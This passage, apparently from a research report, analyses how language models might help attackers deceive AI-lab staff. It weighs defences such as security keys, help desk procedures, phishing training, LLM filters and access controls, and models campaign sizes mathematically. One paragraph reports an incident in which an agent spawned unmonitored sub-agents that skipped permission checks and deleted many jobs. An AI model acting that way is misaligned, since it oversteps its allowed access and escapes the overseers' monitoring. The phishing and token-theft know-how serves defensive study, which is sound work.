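Checking the device at sign-in doesn't necessarily stop someone who copies a token afterwards. One remedy is to bind the token to the device. The device keeps a private key and uses it to prove that it is the rightful holder each time it presents the token, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), a draft technical proposal, would extend this kind of protection to more types of connection, including one that AI agents use to reach tools and data.

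Binding doesn't stop an attacker who has malware running on the engineer's machine, because the malware can send its requests from there. But it does force the attacker to stay on that machine, where security software may detect them, which is much better than letting them work undisturbed from another country.

Shorter sessions also limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend that sessions last no more than 24 hours at the middle of three assurance levels, and set a limit of 12 hours at the highest. They also recommend requiring people to sign in again after an hour of inactivity at the middle level, or 15 minutes at the highest.

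How much a twelve-hour session limit helps depends on what the attacker wants. Twelve hours is plenty of time to search a mailbox for a research method, but copying the weights through the ten-megabit cap described earlier would take about 37 sessions. The attacker would need a new token for each session, although malware still on the machine could steal the next one.

If these measures fail, somebody has to notice the intruder. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft prepared with CISA and the National Security Agency, notes that in many cases of token theft or forgery, only monitoring account activity and logs revealed the problem. Under the draft's division of work, the cloud company issues and signs the tokens, while the customer sets up sign-in and manages sessions. A lab therefore depends on its cloud company to protect the signing keys, because anyone who stole them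 could forge a token without deceiving the lab's staff.

### What officials and labs require

NIST's guidelines require services at the middle assurance level to offer a phishing-resistant sign-in method as an option, but US federal agencies must require staff, contractors and partners to use one when they sign in to federal systems. At the highest level, everyone must use one.

If a lab makes the key optional, an attacker can steer people towards whichever weaker method remains, which is close to what Proofpoint exploited. The federal rule, which also covers contractors and partners, is a better model.

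Other US agencies give similar advice. In December 2025, CISA updated its baseline goals for critical infrastructure in *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025). According to Yubico's *Raising the security bar for critical infrastructure*, the goals call for organisations to use the strongest method available and rank phishing-resistant methods first. Yubico sells security keys, but its account agrees with CISA's advice on Scattered Spider. In January 2026, the FBI urged organisations to replace texted codes with security keys or passkeys that stay on one device, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

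None of this guidance treats the sign-in method as a defence against a disloyal employee. NIST says its levels aren't meant to protect against people who deliberately share their credentials, and that few technical controls can. A security key would have inconvenienced the forum members who got into Claude Mythos Preview but not stopped them, because the contractor in their group could have plugged it in.

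Of the companies that run frontier labs, Google has been the most specific in the evidence above. It told KrebsOnSecurity that security keys were the basis of all account access, but that statement is eight years old and doesn't establish that Anthropic or OpenAI has the same rule. RAND puts hardware keys for sensitive access at only the second of its five security levels, so a lab that claims to resist states should already have them. A lab that says it requires keys would be more informative if it also said whether the rule covers every contractor, whether any weaker method still works, and who can enrol a new key.

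## What stops deception that does not need a password?

A lab that requires a security key for every sign-in can still lose its secrets to an attacker who tricks staff into helping. The attacker can ask the help desk to reset an account, ask an engineer to run a program or approve a code change, ask an employee to send a file, or get a researcher talking about work. In each case, the person who agrees has signed in properly and is allowed to do what the attacker wants.

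The evidence supports fixed procedures and tight limits on access more than teaching people to notice lies. Training has a very small measured effect, and filters can detect few signs of deception when a request comes from a real colleague's account.

### A reset by phone

In August 2023, hackers badly disrupted Clorox, the US bleach maker, after somebody phoned its help desk, which the technology contractor Cognizant ran. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 and quoted from the calls in its complaint. According to Clorox, the caller posed as an employee who had no password and couldn't connect. The agent gave out a new password without checking the caller's identity, and also reset the employee's second sign-in factor. The caller then took over the account of somebody in IT security in the same way. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million.

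Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help desk work, that it had done this work reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was to blame. Clorox's account is unusually detailed because it quotes the calls, but it is only one side's version. None of the steps it describes requires AI.

The check that the agent allegedly skipped was also weak. According to the complaint, callers who couldn't use the self-service tool had to give their username and their manager's name. A model that has mapped a workforce could probably supply both. Birthdays, start dates and staff numbers have the same weakness, especially after a supplier has leaked them. An attacker can also copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

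A lab can base resets on things that are harder to fake:

- An employee who loses one security key signs in with the spare and never needs the help desk.
- Somebody who has lost both keys comes to an office with an identity document and collects a new one in person.
- For an employee who is far away, a manager approves the reset from their own account with their own key, after reaching the employee on a number the company already holds.
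- The help desk notifies every address and device on file and waits some hours before it restores access, so that the real employee can object.
- Ordinary agents have no power to reset the accounts of people who can reach the model weights.

These rules will sometimes lock an honest engineer out for a day, possibly just before a deadline. A lab has to accept that in advance, because an agent who can make exceptions for urgent cases will make them for an attacker who sounds urgent.

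### When does calling back work?

For other unusual requests, the standard advice is to end the conversation, look up the person's number in the company's own directory and call them. An attacker can easily fake a call or message from a colleague, but would find it much harder to answer a call to the colleague's real phone. Confirming through a second channel, such as checking an emailed request in the chat system, works similarly.

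Confirming a request through a second channel fails if the attacker controls that channel too. A stolen session token may open both email and chat, so the "colleague" who confirms the request in chat could be the attacker. Criminals can also move a phone number to another SIM card, and an employee in a hurry may ring the number in the suspicious message. An attacker can also use a conference programme to time the request for when the real colleague is on stage and can't answer.

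Strangers are harder to check because the company has no phone number on file for them. The axios maintainer apparently didn't know the supposed founder he was dealing with. He could have contacted the founder's company through its public website, but few people do that before a friendly meeting. A call-back also doesn't help if the colleague really made the request, either because somebody deceived them first or because they are working for somebody else.

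A junior employee may also not want to ring an executive and ask whether an instruction was genuine. Making the call compulsory for a short list of actions, such as sending research files outside the company or adding somebody to a restricted project, helps because the call then doesn't accuse anyone. There seems to be no published trial of how often employees follow such a rule under pressure, so the case for it rests mostly on logic and on incidents such as Arup's, where a check with head office exposed the fraud too late.

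### Does training help?

Companies usually respond to phishing by training their staff. The best test of this training is an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation, during eight monthly rounds of test emails in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed it in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups of nearly 4,000 each. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a test link saw a training page. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

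Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent, or 1.7 percentage points across all the emails. The effect is statistically significant but very small compared with the effect of the pretext. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker who switched from the email about enrolling for benefits (7.6 per cent) to the one about vacation would raise the click rate by more than ten times as much as training lowered it. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once.

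The 1.7 points measure the programme's effect across the whole organisation, and good training might do more for somebody who paid attention. People who never clicked never saw the training page, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who hadn't. They may have been more careful people already, although completing a page of static advice had no such association. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently people had taken the standard annual security course and whether they clicked.

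Other large studies are at least as discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found no benefit from this kind of training, and some sign of harm. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a large-scale reproduction, also found that training didn't work. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training people later, when they were under less time pressure, worked as well as training them immediately, that rewards didn't help, and that training could make people overconfident. If timing and rewards matter so little, training may help only by reminding people that phishing exists.

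Little is known about training people to resist messages written for them personally. The San Diego programme tailored some lessons to the email, but it sent the same emails to thousands of people. The tailoring didn't clearly help. The simple average click rates over the ten emails were 12.0 and 12.1 per cent for the two groups with tailored lessons, 12.2 and 11.9 for the two with general ones, and 13.8 for the control group. Heiding and colleagues suggest that language models could adapt training to each employee, but they didn't test the idea.

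Teaching people to report suspicious messages quickly may be more useful. *Phishing in Organizations* also tested whether a company could use its employees as a shared phishing detector, and found this practical. Reporting works better against large campaigns. If each recipient independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a message, the chance of at least one report is over 99 per cent with a hundred recipients, but only about 40 per cent with ten. State operators who write to fewer than ten people therefore avoid much of the protection that a large workforce could give.

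### Can a language model filter the messages?

In the same paper that measured how well models write phishing emails, Heiding and colleagues also tested how well models detect them. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o 381 emails (363 phishing and 18 legitimate) and had each model score how suspicious each email was.

Phishing detection evidently depends heavily on which model is used and what it is asked. Claude caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o caught only 15 per cent of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to their volunteers, and flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. In a smaller test, five models detected more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was, but the first question also led Mistral's model to flag many legitimate emails.

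Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but this is much weaker evidence than its detection rate, because a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15 per cent could still have produced no errors in so small a sample. Suppose the invented lab's two thousand staff receive 100,000 emails a day. A false-alarm rate of just 1 per cent would flag a thousand genuine emails daily, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Screening all 100,000 would cost roughly $300 to $900 a day at the prices Heiding and colleagues give, so false alarms are a bigger obstacle than cost.

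Still, a filter like this would probably improve on what many organisations have, since the commercial filter in the German university experiment missed almost every test email. Current models are also much better than those in the test. Oddly, Claude caught every email written by a model or an expert but only 81 per cent of ordinary phishing. It often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, which suggests it was partly detecting the researchers' makeshift email domain.

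That clue disappears when the attacker writes from a real colleague's account. Suppose the account belongs to somebody on the engineer's team, and the message asks her for last week's test results. The address is right, the message needs no link, and the team sends requests like this all day. The text may not show that someone else is typing, and if it doesn't, even a more capable model can't detect the deception from the message alone.

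The account's activity may offer better clues. A security team can look for a sign-in from an unfamiliar machine, or somebody suddenly opening documents from a project they don't work on. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to search employees' activity and document access logs for suspicious behaviour, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. A patient attacker who reads only what the real employee would read could still go unnoticed.

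### Making one mistake worth less

Even if some deception will always succeed, a lab can limit what the attacker gains from it. Anthropic described its main controls in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard, and its February 2026 risk report lists ten of them. The table shows how such controls would change the result of one successful deception at the invented lab.

| What happens | Without the control | With the control | What still gets through |
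|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens a file containing malware | The attacker controls her laptop | The laptop runs only approved software, so the malware doesn't start | Attacks that misuse approved programs |
| The attacker gets her session token | The attacker works from a private server | Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks | Requests sent from her own laptop |
| The attacker can act as her | Files from across the company are readable | Only her own projects are readable | The research she works on |
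| The attacker requests access to the weights | The request succeeds if she has the right | A second employee has to approve it, and access expires | A careless or deceived approver |
| The attacker starts copying the weights | The copy may finish in hours | A limit on outgoing data stretches it to weeks | Anything small |

Approved-software rules are probably less effective for engineers than for most employees. An accountant needs a few programs that rarely change, but an engineer writes and runs new code all day, and an approved scripting language will run malicious scripts as well as useful ones. Anthropic claims only that its rule, together with its other security software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

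Narrow access rights help against every kind of deception, including a conversation in a bar, because people can't reveal what they have never seen. But they are hard to maintain, because employees keep their old permissions when they change teams, and managers grant broad access to save time.

An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the access is temporary. How much the second person adds depends on how carefully they check. An approver who sees twenty similar requests a day may approve another without reading it, and a language model can write a plausible reason. When a request doesn't match work the approver already knows about, they should at least speak to the person who made it.

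Code changes can go through a similar check. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a digital signature on every change. The signature shows whose key was used but not whether an attacker used it, so the reviewer still has to read the code.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time until theft before detection would be very difficult. Such limits do almost nothing to protect research methods, since a one-megabyte document would pass through the ten-megabit cap in the earlier example in less than a second.

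AI agents complicate these defenses, because an attacker who controls an engineer's machine may also be able to direct the agents that work for her. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes an accident that shows the problem. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, so Anthropic learned about them only from the damage. It has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

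Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop a determined state. The ASL-3 standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as any insider who can get access to systems that process the weights. If an intelligence service deceived an engineer with that access, the attack could fall under the first exclusion, and its activity on the company's systems would look much like an insider's. According to ai.rud.is, the August report says that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. The report also withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying them, so outsiders can't tell how complete any particular control is.

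### What labs ask of their own staff

Labs have also begun using security measures more often associated with government agencies. OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts public and private meeting rooms in areas with different access rules, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report. At Meta, staff from outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

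Staff also have to change their habits. The Korea Daily reports that employees of leading labs have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe office whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. OpenAI's security briefings use historical cases in which foreign services tried to entrap diplomats. These briefings may have the same weakness as phishing training, and no comparable trial has tested them. But a spy who befriends a researcher over several months gives the researcher more time to become suspicious than an email does. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), a former FBI counterintelligence operative lists warning signs such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive work and encouragement to keep secrets.

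Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to recruitment data cited by Ma. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22 in a year. These figures don't show whether the new teams catch anyone.

Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes the work based on job advertisements. OpenAI wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance to piece together evidence from logs, access records, public sources and interviews. The tools include software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company and sudden unusual behaviour by employees. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

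Some of these measures intrude heavily on employees' privacy. Huxiu reports that security officers recommend checks on people's social lives and finances, and even lie detector tests. US law bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, with some exceptions, and their accuracy is doubtful. Monitoring will also flag many innocent people, because spies are rare and employees work late or download a lot of files for ordinary reasons. Suspicion may well fall disproportionately on staff with family in China or the Gulf. Monitoring logs can also identify someone who speaks to a journalist or regulator, so a lab that wants staff to raise safety concerns has a reason to restrict who can search them.

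Closed offices and narrow access also make research harder. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring team's results may repeat its mistakes or miss a safety problem. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants both companies to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict staff access further. But *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that such measures could slow model development. Labs racing their competitors will therefore be tempted to delay them.

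Executives know the most about a lab's plans and can overrule the people who protect them. Huxiu reports that corporate security teams have no veto over executives. The former FBI operative told Fortune that an executive may already be emotionally invested in a relationship by the time anyone raises concerns. He recommends giving others a way to intervene when the executive won't listen.

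## Does a large, public workforce become markedly easier to penetrate?

A lab with thousands of staff was already easy to penetrate if the attacker only needed one person to click a link. Success was close to certain, so language models can't add much to the attacker's chances. They matter more to a spy who can risk approaching only a few people, or who doesn't know which people to approach. A simple probability model shows why, although some of its assumptions are poor.

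### One click was never the hard part

Suppose an attacker writes to n people, and each has the same chance p of clicking, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the click rates that Czybik and colleagues measured at a German university. The rate for generic messages is the average across their two generic emails.

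| Message | Click rate (p) | At least one click from 5 people | At least one click from 50 people | People needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 18% | 86% | 18 |
| Tailored by models | 10.0% | 41% | over 99% | 7 |
| Tailored by a skilled person | 24.2% | 75% | over 99% | 3 |

An attacker who sent the same email to fifty targets would fail about one time in seven, and tailoring each email would remove most of that risk. With five targets, tailoring more than doubles the chance of success. In general, a higher click rate matters a lot when the expected number of clicks (n × p) is well below one and hardly at all when it is well above one.

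The gain at five targets is probably smaller than the table suggests. The model's generic email had a 6.0 per cent success rate among people with public information about them. At that rate, five messages give a 27 per cent chance instead of 18.

Security companies were making the same point long before language models could write convincing emails. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report 2013* (2013) used data from a company that runs phishing tests and found that sending three emails gave a better than even chance of a click, and sending ten made one almost certain. This implies a click rate of a little over 20 per cent per email, close to what the skilled writer achieved at the university.

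More recent tests have found much lower rates. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives Verizon's latest medians as 1.4 per cent for test emails and 2 per cent for tests by phone or text message. At 1.4 per cent, fifty emails have a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one click, so AI would have more room to help. But an attacker who writes to all two thousand people at the invented lab should still expect 28 clicks. The gap between 1.4 and over 20 per cent is far bigger than any effect of tailoring in the university experiment, so p depends more on the organisation and the pretext than on whether a model wrote the message.

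### What size and publicity add

Most of a lab's staff can't reach what the attacker wants. Suppose only 20 of the invented lab's 2,000 employees have useful access, and the attacker sends ten tailored messages with a 10 per cent click rate. If the attacker picks the recipients at random, the chance that someone with useful access clicks is about 1 per cent. If the attacker uses a good map of the workforce to include three people with useful access among the ten, the chance is 27 per cent.

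Choosing targets well therefore helps the attacker much more in this example than writing well. The attacker could also write to all 2,000 people, which gives an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 clicks. Writing that many messages by hand was hardly practical without a lot of staff, but a model makes it easy. However, writing to everyone also gives the other 1,980 people a chance to notice the attack.

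It is unclear whether a model would choose targets better than a human analyst, because nobody has tested its guesses about who has access to what, and an analyst can make the same guesses more slowly. Both will probably guess better the more a workforce publishes.

Publicity may make a person easier to find, but it doesn't seem to make them easier to deceive, at least with the small models in the university experiment. An attacker who targets five people from the group with the longest public profiles has a 28 per cent chance of getting at least one click, compared with 49 per cent for five people from the group with the shortest.

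### From a click to usable access

Let q be the chance that a person who clicks also gives the attacker usable access. The chance of at least one foothold is then 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ, and the expected number of footholds is n × p × q.

Experiments give a rough idea of q where a password is enough to get in. In Bethany and colleagues' university experiment, about 44 per cent of the people who clicked entered their sign-in details. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 73 per cent of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling code in an attached document. Nobody seems to have measured q for an organisation that requires phishing-resistant authentication. Security keys protected all three Cloudflare employees who gave away their passwords, but three cases are too few to distinguish a q of 1 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

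The values of q used here are only illustrative: 40 per cent at a lab where relay phishing works, and 1 per cent at a lab that requires security keys and has closed most of the ways round them. Fifty tailored messages with a 10 per cent click rate would produce 50 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 2 expected footholds at the first lab, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. At the second lab they would produce 0.05 expected footholds, with a 5 per cent chance of at least one.

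The attacker can try to make up for this by sending more messages. Writing to all 2,000 people at the second lab brings the expected number back to 2 and the chance of at least one to 86 per cent. At the university experiment's three cents per email, this costs about $60. On these figures, an attacker can offset a lab's forty-fold cut in the value of each message by sending forty times as many.

AI might also raise q. Device code phishing and help desk calls still depend on persuasion, so a model that can answer questions and keep a story consistent could be useful after the click as well as before it. The attacks that don't need a password have their own p and q, which are even less well known.

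### How many messages before somebody reports one?

Each extra message also raises the attacker's chance of getting caught. If staff report 5 per cent of messages, the chance that none is reported falls from 77 per cent for five messages to 8 per cent for fifty.

A 5 per cent reporting rate may slightly favour the attacker. According to Verizon's 2025 figures, cited by DomainTools, the usual rate is 5 per cent, but the rate among recently trained employees is about 21 per cent. At 21 per cent, there would be less than a one-in-three chance that none of five messages was reported. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages, and they reported 9.4 per cent of the test emails. But those emails imitated broad campaigns, and survey evidence suggests that people report closely tailored emails less often.

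A spy may want access that nobody knows about. Suppose that each recipient gives the attacker access, reports the message, or does neither, and that r is the chance of a report. The chance of at least one foothold and no reports is

(1 − r)ⁿ − (1 − r − pq)ⁿ

The next table uses a click rate of 10 per cent and a reporting rate of 5 per cent. Only the click rate comes from the university experiment, and the values of q are the illustrative ones above.

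| People contacted | Foothold, q = 40% | Foothold, q = 1% | No report | Foothold and no report, q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 0.5% | 77% | 15% |
| 14 | 44% | 1.4% | 49% | 22% |
| 50 | 87% | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 86% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An attacker who wants to avoid notice does best to send about fourteen messages, since each one after that adds more risk than opportunity. The known campaigns against OpenAI staff and AI policy experts each targeted fewer than ten people. That is consistent with attackers who worried about being noticed, but they may simply have had few people in mind.

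At its best size, the quiet campaign succeeds about 10 per cent of the time with generic messages, 22 per cent with the models' messages and 39 per cent with the skilled writer's. So a model can roughly double the chances of a careful attacker who has no skilled writer. At the lab with strong sign-in, where q is 1 per cent, no number of messages gives the attacker even a 1 per cent chance of quiet success.

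This overstates the attacker's difficulty in one way, because a report doesn't stop the attack until somebody reads it, recognises the attack, finds the other recipients and shuts down any stolen sessions. In Verizon's 2013 data, about half of the clicks came within twelve hours of the email. An attacker who needs one mailbox for one evening may not mind a report the next morning, so the 2,000-person campaign looks attractive again. An early report matters more to an attacker who has to stay inside for weeks to copy the model weights.

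A patient attacker may also do better than one who writes to many people at once. Suppose the attacker writes to five people every month from fresh accounts, and a report ruins only that month's attempt. The chance of at least one undetected foothold in a year is about 86 per cent at the lab with weak sign-in and about 5 per cent at the lab with strong sign-in. These figures assume that the security team learns nothing from the reports, which a competent team would. The threat is still serious, and it requires only sixty messages, which a skilled person could research and write in seven hours.

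### Why independence is a poor assumption

The model treats each employee's chance of falling for an attack as independent, but employees share an email filter, read some of the same messages and talk to each other.

Sending every recipient the same pretext can greatly change the chance of at least one click. Suppose half of all pretexts are good and fool 20 per cent of recipients, while the other half fool nobody. The average click rate is still 10 per cent, but if the attacker sends one pretext to fifty people, the chance of at least one click is only about 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the pretext is bad and fools nobody. The wide spread of click rates in the San Diego training experiment suggests that pretexts differ this much.

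Using a model to tailor each message partly protects the attacker against this, because fifty different messages are unlikely to all be bad for the same reason. But the messages may still share sender names, sending accounts, web addresses or the model's typical phrasing, and a filter could use any of these to catch the whole campaign.

Filters and warnings also affect many people at once. In *Phishing in Organizations*, participants who saw a warning on the test emails clicked on 3 to 4 per cent of them, compared with about 10 per cent for participants who saw no warning. Warnings therefore reduced clicks by roughly as much as tailoring increases them. But a system can only attach a warning to an email it has flagged as suspicious, and the German university's filter flagged almost nothing.

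Some people also seem more likely to click than others. The employees in *Phishing in Organizations* each received eight test emails and clicked on 5.67 per cent of them. If everybody had been equally likely to click each time, about 37 per cent would have clicked at least once, and 19 per cent of those would have clicked again. In fact, 32 per cent clicked at least once, and 31 per cent of those clicked again. Some of this difference comes from the warnings, which only some groups saw, but some people do seem to click repeatedly. An attacker who could identify them would need far fewer messages.

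Reports came from an even smaller group. If all employees had been equally likely to report, a reporting rate of 9.4 per cent would mean that about 54 per cent of them reported at least one test email, but only 29 per cent did. Detection therefore depends on a conscientious minority. An attacker who sends five messages might not reach any of these people, but one who sends fifty almost certainly would.

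Large campaigns do worse when employees warn each other. If one engineer posts a suspicious email in a team chat, p falls for everybody who reads the post. The model above ignores this, so it probably overestimates the success of an attacker who writes to everyone, at least after the first hour or so.

### The case for a marked change

Attackers used to choose between sending many crude messages and sending a few careful ones. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains this trade-off by defining the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. High development costs pushed attackers towards targeting many victims, and tailoring the attack to each one took too much human work.

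A language model largely removes that second cost. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate that generating one tailored email costs $0.002 to $0.004, so 2,000 emails would cost $4 to $8, excluding research on the recipients. An attacker can therefore also write to a technician with a two-line profile, whom no analyst would have bothered with.

Fluency used to be scarce as well. An intelligence service may have plenty of hackers but only a handful of people who can write like an American machine learning engineer. Long conversations make this shortage worse. Suppose a friendly correspondence with one person takes ten minutes a day for two working weeks. Corresponding with 2,000 people would then take about 3,300 hours, or more than forty fluent and technically competent people working full-time for those two weeks. A model could do it with a few people supervising.

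Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual operators. One of its examples is a single French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting one successful technique slightly to each. He tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed. The case shows how quickly one attacker can now cover an industry. But he mainly tricked automated systems into handing over keys, and the hacktivist mainly exploited flaws in websites, so neither case is much evidence of how easily people are deceived.

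The gap Anthropic describes is also between states and individuals. If individuals are catching up with states, the number of capable attackers grows, but the most capable states haven't necessarily become much better at breaking into labs.

### States could always pay for labour

Writing 30,000 messages by hand, at seven minutes each, takes 3,500 hours. That many messages is enough to write to everybody at the invented lab fifteen times, or to everybody at fifteen such labs once. RAND's typical leading state operation has a hundred people for a year, and they could write all of the messages in a little under a working week. A state that replaced writers like the one in the university experiment with those models would have spent less money but got fewer clicks.

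The 20,000 online approaches that MI5 reported in 2023 suggest that states did pay for this kind of work. They still pay people to do things that a model can't. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) describes US charges against a man whom Russia allegedly paid to follow employees of Palantir, a US defence technology company. Investigators reportedly found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. If the allegations are true, a government that could have profiled the whole company cheaply still chose to pay someone to follow a few of its employees in person.

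The equation about profits also doesn't describe spies well. A criminal who expects $500 from each victim can't spend an hour on each, but a state that wants a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars can spend a month on one engineer, and could have done so in 2015.

Broader data on breaches doesn't show a surge in deception either. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), phishing was the way in for 16 per cent of breaches, the same as the year before, while exploiting software flaws rose to 31 per cent. Pretexting, or using an invented story to build trust, reached 6 per cent. Attackers were using AI by then, and the median attacker used it or researched its use for 15 techniques.

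Spies may need to deceive people less often than they used to. In its 2013 report, Verizon found that more than 95 per cent of state-affiliated espionage attacks used phishing. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025), attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 70 per cent of espionage breaches. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the companies that supply the data have changed. AI could further reduce the need for deception. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose automated search of network devices produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. A state with a steady supply of such flaws would have less need for phishing.

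An intruder with a foothold also still needs much more access to reach the model weights. An isolated network that stops an intruder with one engineer's account will probably stop an intruder with ten similar accounts, because all ten face the same barrier. Extra accounts help only if some of them have different access.

### How each side can answer

Someone who expects a marked change can fairly object that 3,500 hours is the wrong measure, because the workers must be skilled, available at the right moment and willing to do dull work. Only a few governments can assemble a hundred such people. A smaller state or a private hacking firm couldn't have tried this in 2020 but perhaps can now. If the number of capable attackers rises from five to twenty, a lab faces about four times as many attempts, even if none of the original five has improved.

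The Verizon figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. They are shares, so phishing can stay at 16 per cent while the number of phishing breaches rises. The latest data ends in November 2025, before most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 account. And a spy who quietly reads one mailbox may never appear in any statistics, even though one mailbox could be enough to steal research methods, if not weights.

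The sceptic can accept most of this and reply that q matters more than the number of attackers. Twenty attackers facing a lab with well-enforced security keys may get fewer footholds than five facing a lab without them. In the illustration above, strong sign-in cuts the value of each message forty-fold, and neither tailoring nor a fourfold increase in attackers comes close to making up for that. A newcomer who gets in also needs the skill to go further unnoticed, although AI is helping with that too.

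The sceptic seems to have the better argument about the most capable states. These states already had the staff, apparently preferred small campaigns, and mostly faced obstacles further inside their targets. The case for a marked change is stronger for less capable attackers, and strongest at labs and suppliers where a deceived person's password or approval still gives access to something valuable. The change is hard to quantify because nobody outside the labs knows q.

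### What would tell the two views apart

The most direct test would be an experiment at a lab. Two equally skilled teams of hired testers would have the same number of weeks to get into employees' accounts, one with current models and one without. The uplift would be the difference in how many accounts each team reached before anybody stopped it, not in how many clicks on phishing links it got. Repeating the experiment with small and large target lists would show whether AI mainly improves careful campaigns or makes mass ones workable. The result might not apply to other labs, but it would be better evidence than anything published so far.

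If labour limited the size of past campaigns, attackers should now be sending a lab hundreds of different tailored messages at once, or keeping up dozens of long conversations. If attackers kept campaigns small mainly to avoid notice, each campaign should still target around ten people, perhaps with better-chosen targets and more frequent attempts. The two known campaigns favour the second explanation, but two is a very small sample.

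The attacker's identity would also matter. A confirmed break-in through a lab's staff by a small state, or by one person with no particular skill, would be strong evidence that the labour gap once protected labs and no longer does. Repeated break-ins by the few intelligence services that were always capable of them would be much weaker evidence of change.

Labs already have some of the answer in their own records. They could publish how many tailored approaches staff report per thousand employees, how many accounts attackers compromise, and which sign-in method each of those accounts used. If reported approaches rose steeply while compromised accounts stayed near zero, labs would have more attempts to handle but wouldn't have become much easier to penetrate.

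A lab could also use decoy employees with dull jobs and almost no public presence to tell whether an attacker is targeting the whole workforce or only selected people. No careful analyst would choose these decoys, so if they start to receive well-researched personal messages, somebody is probably writing to everyone.
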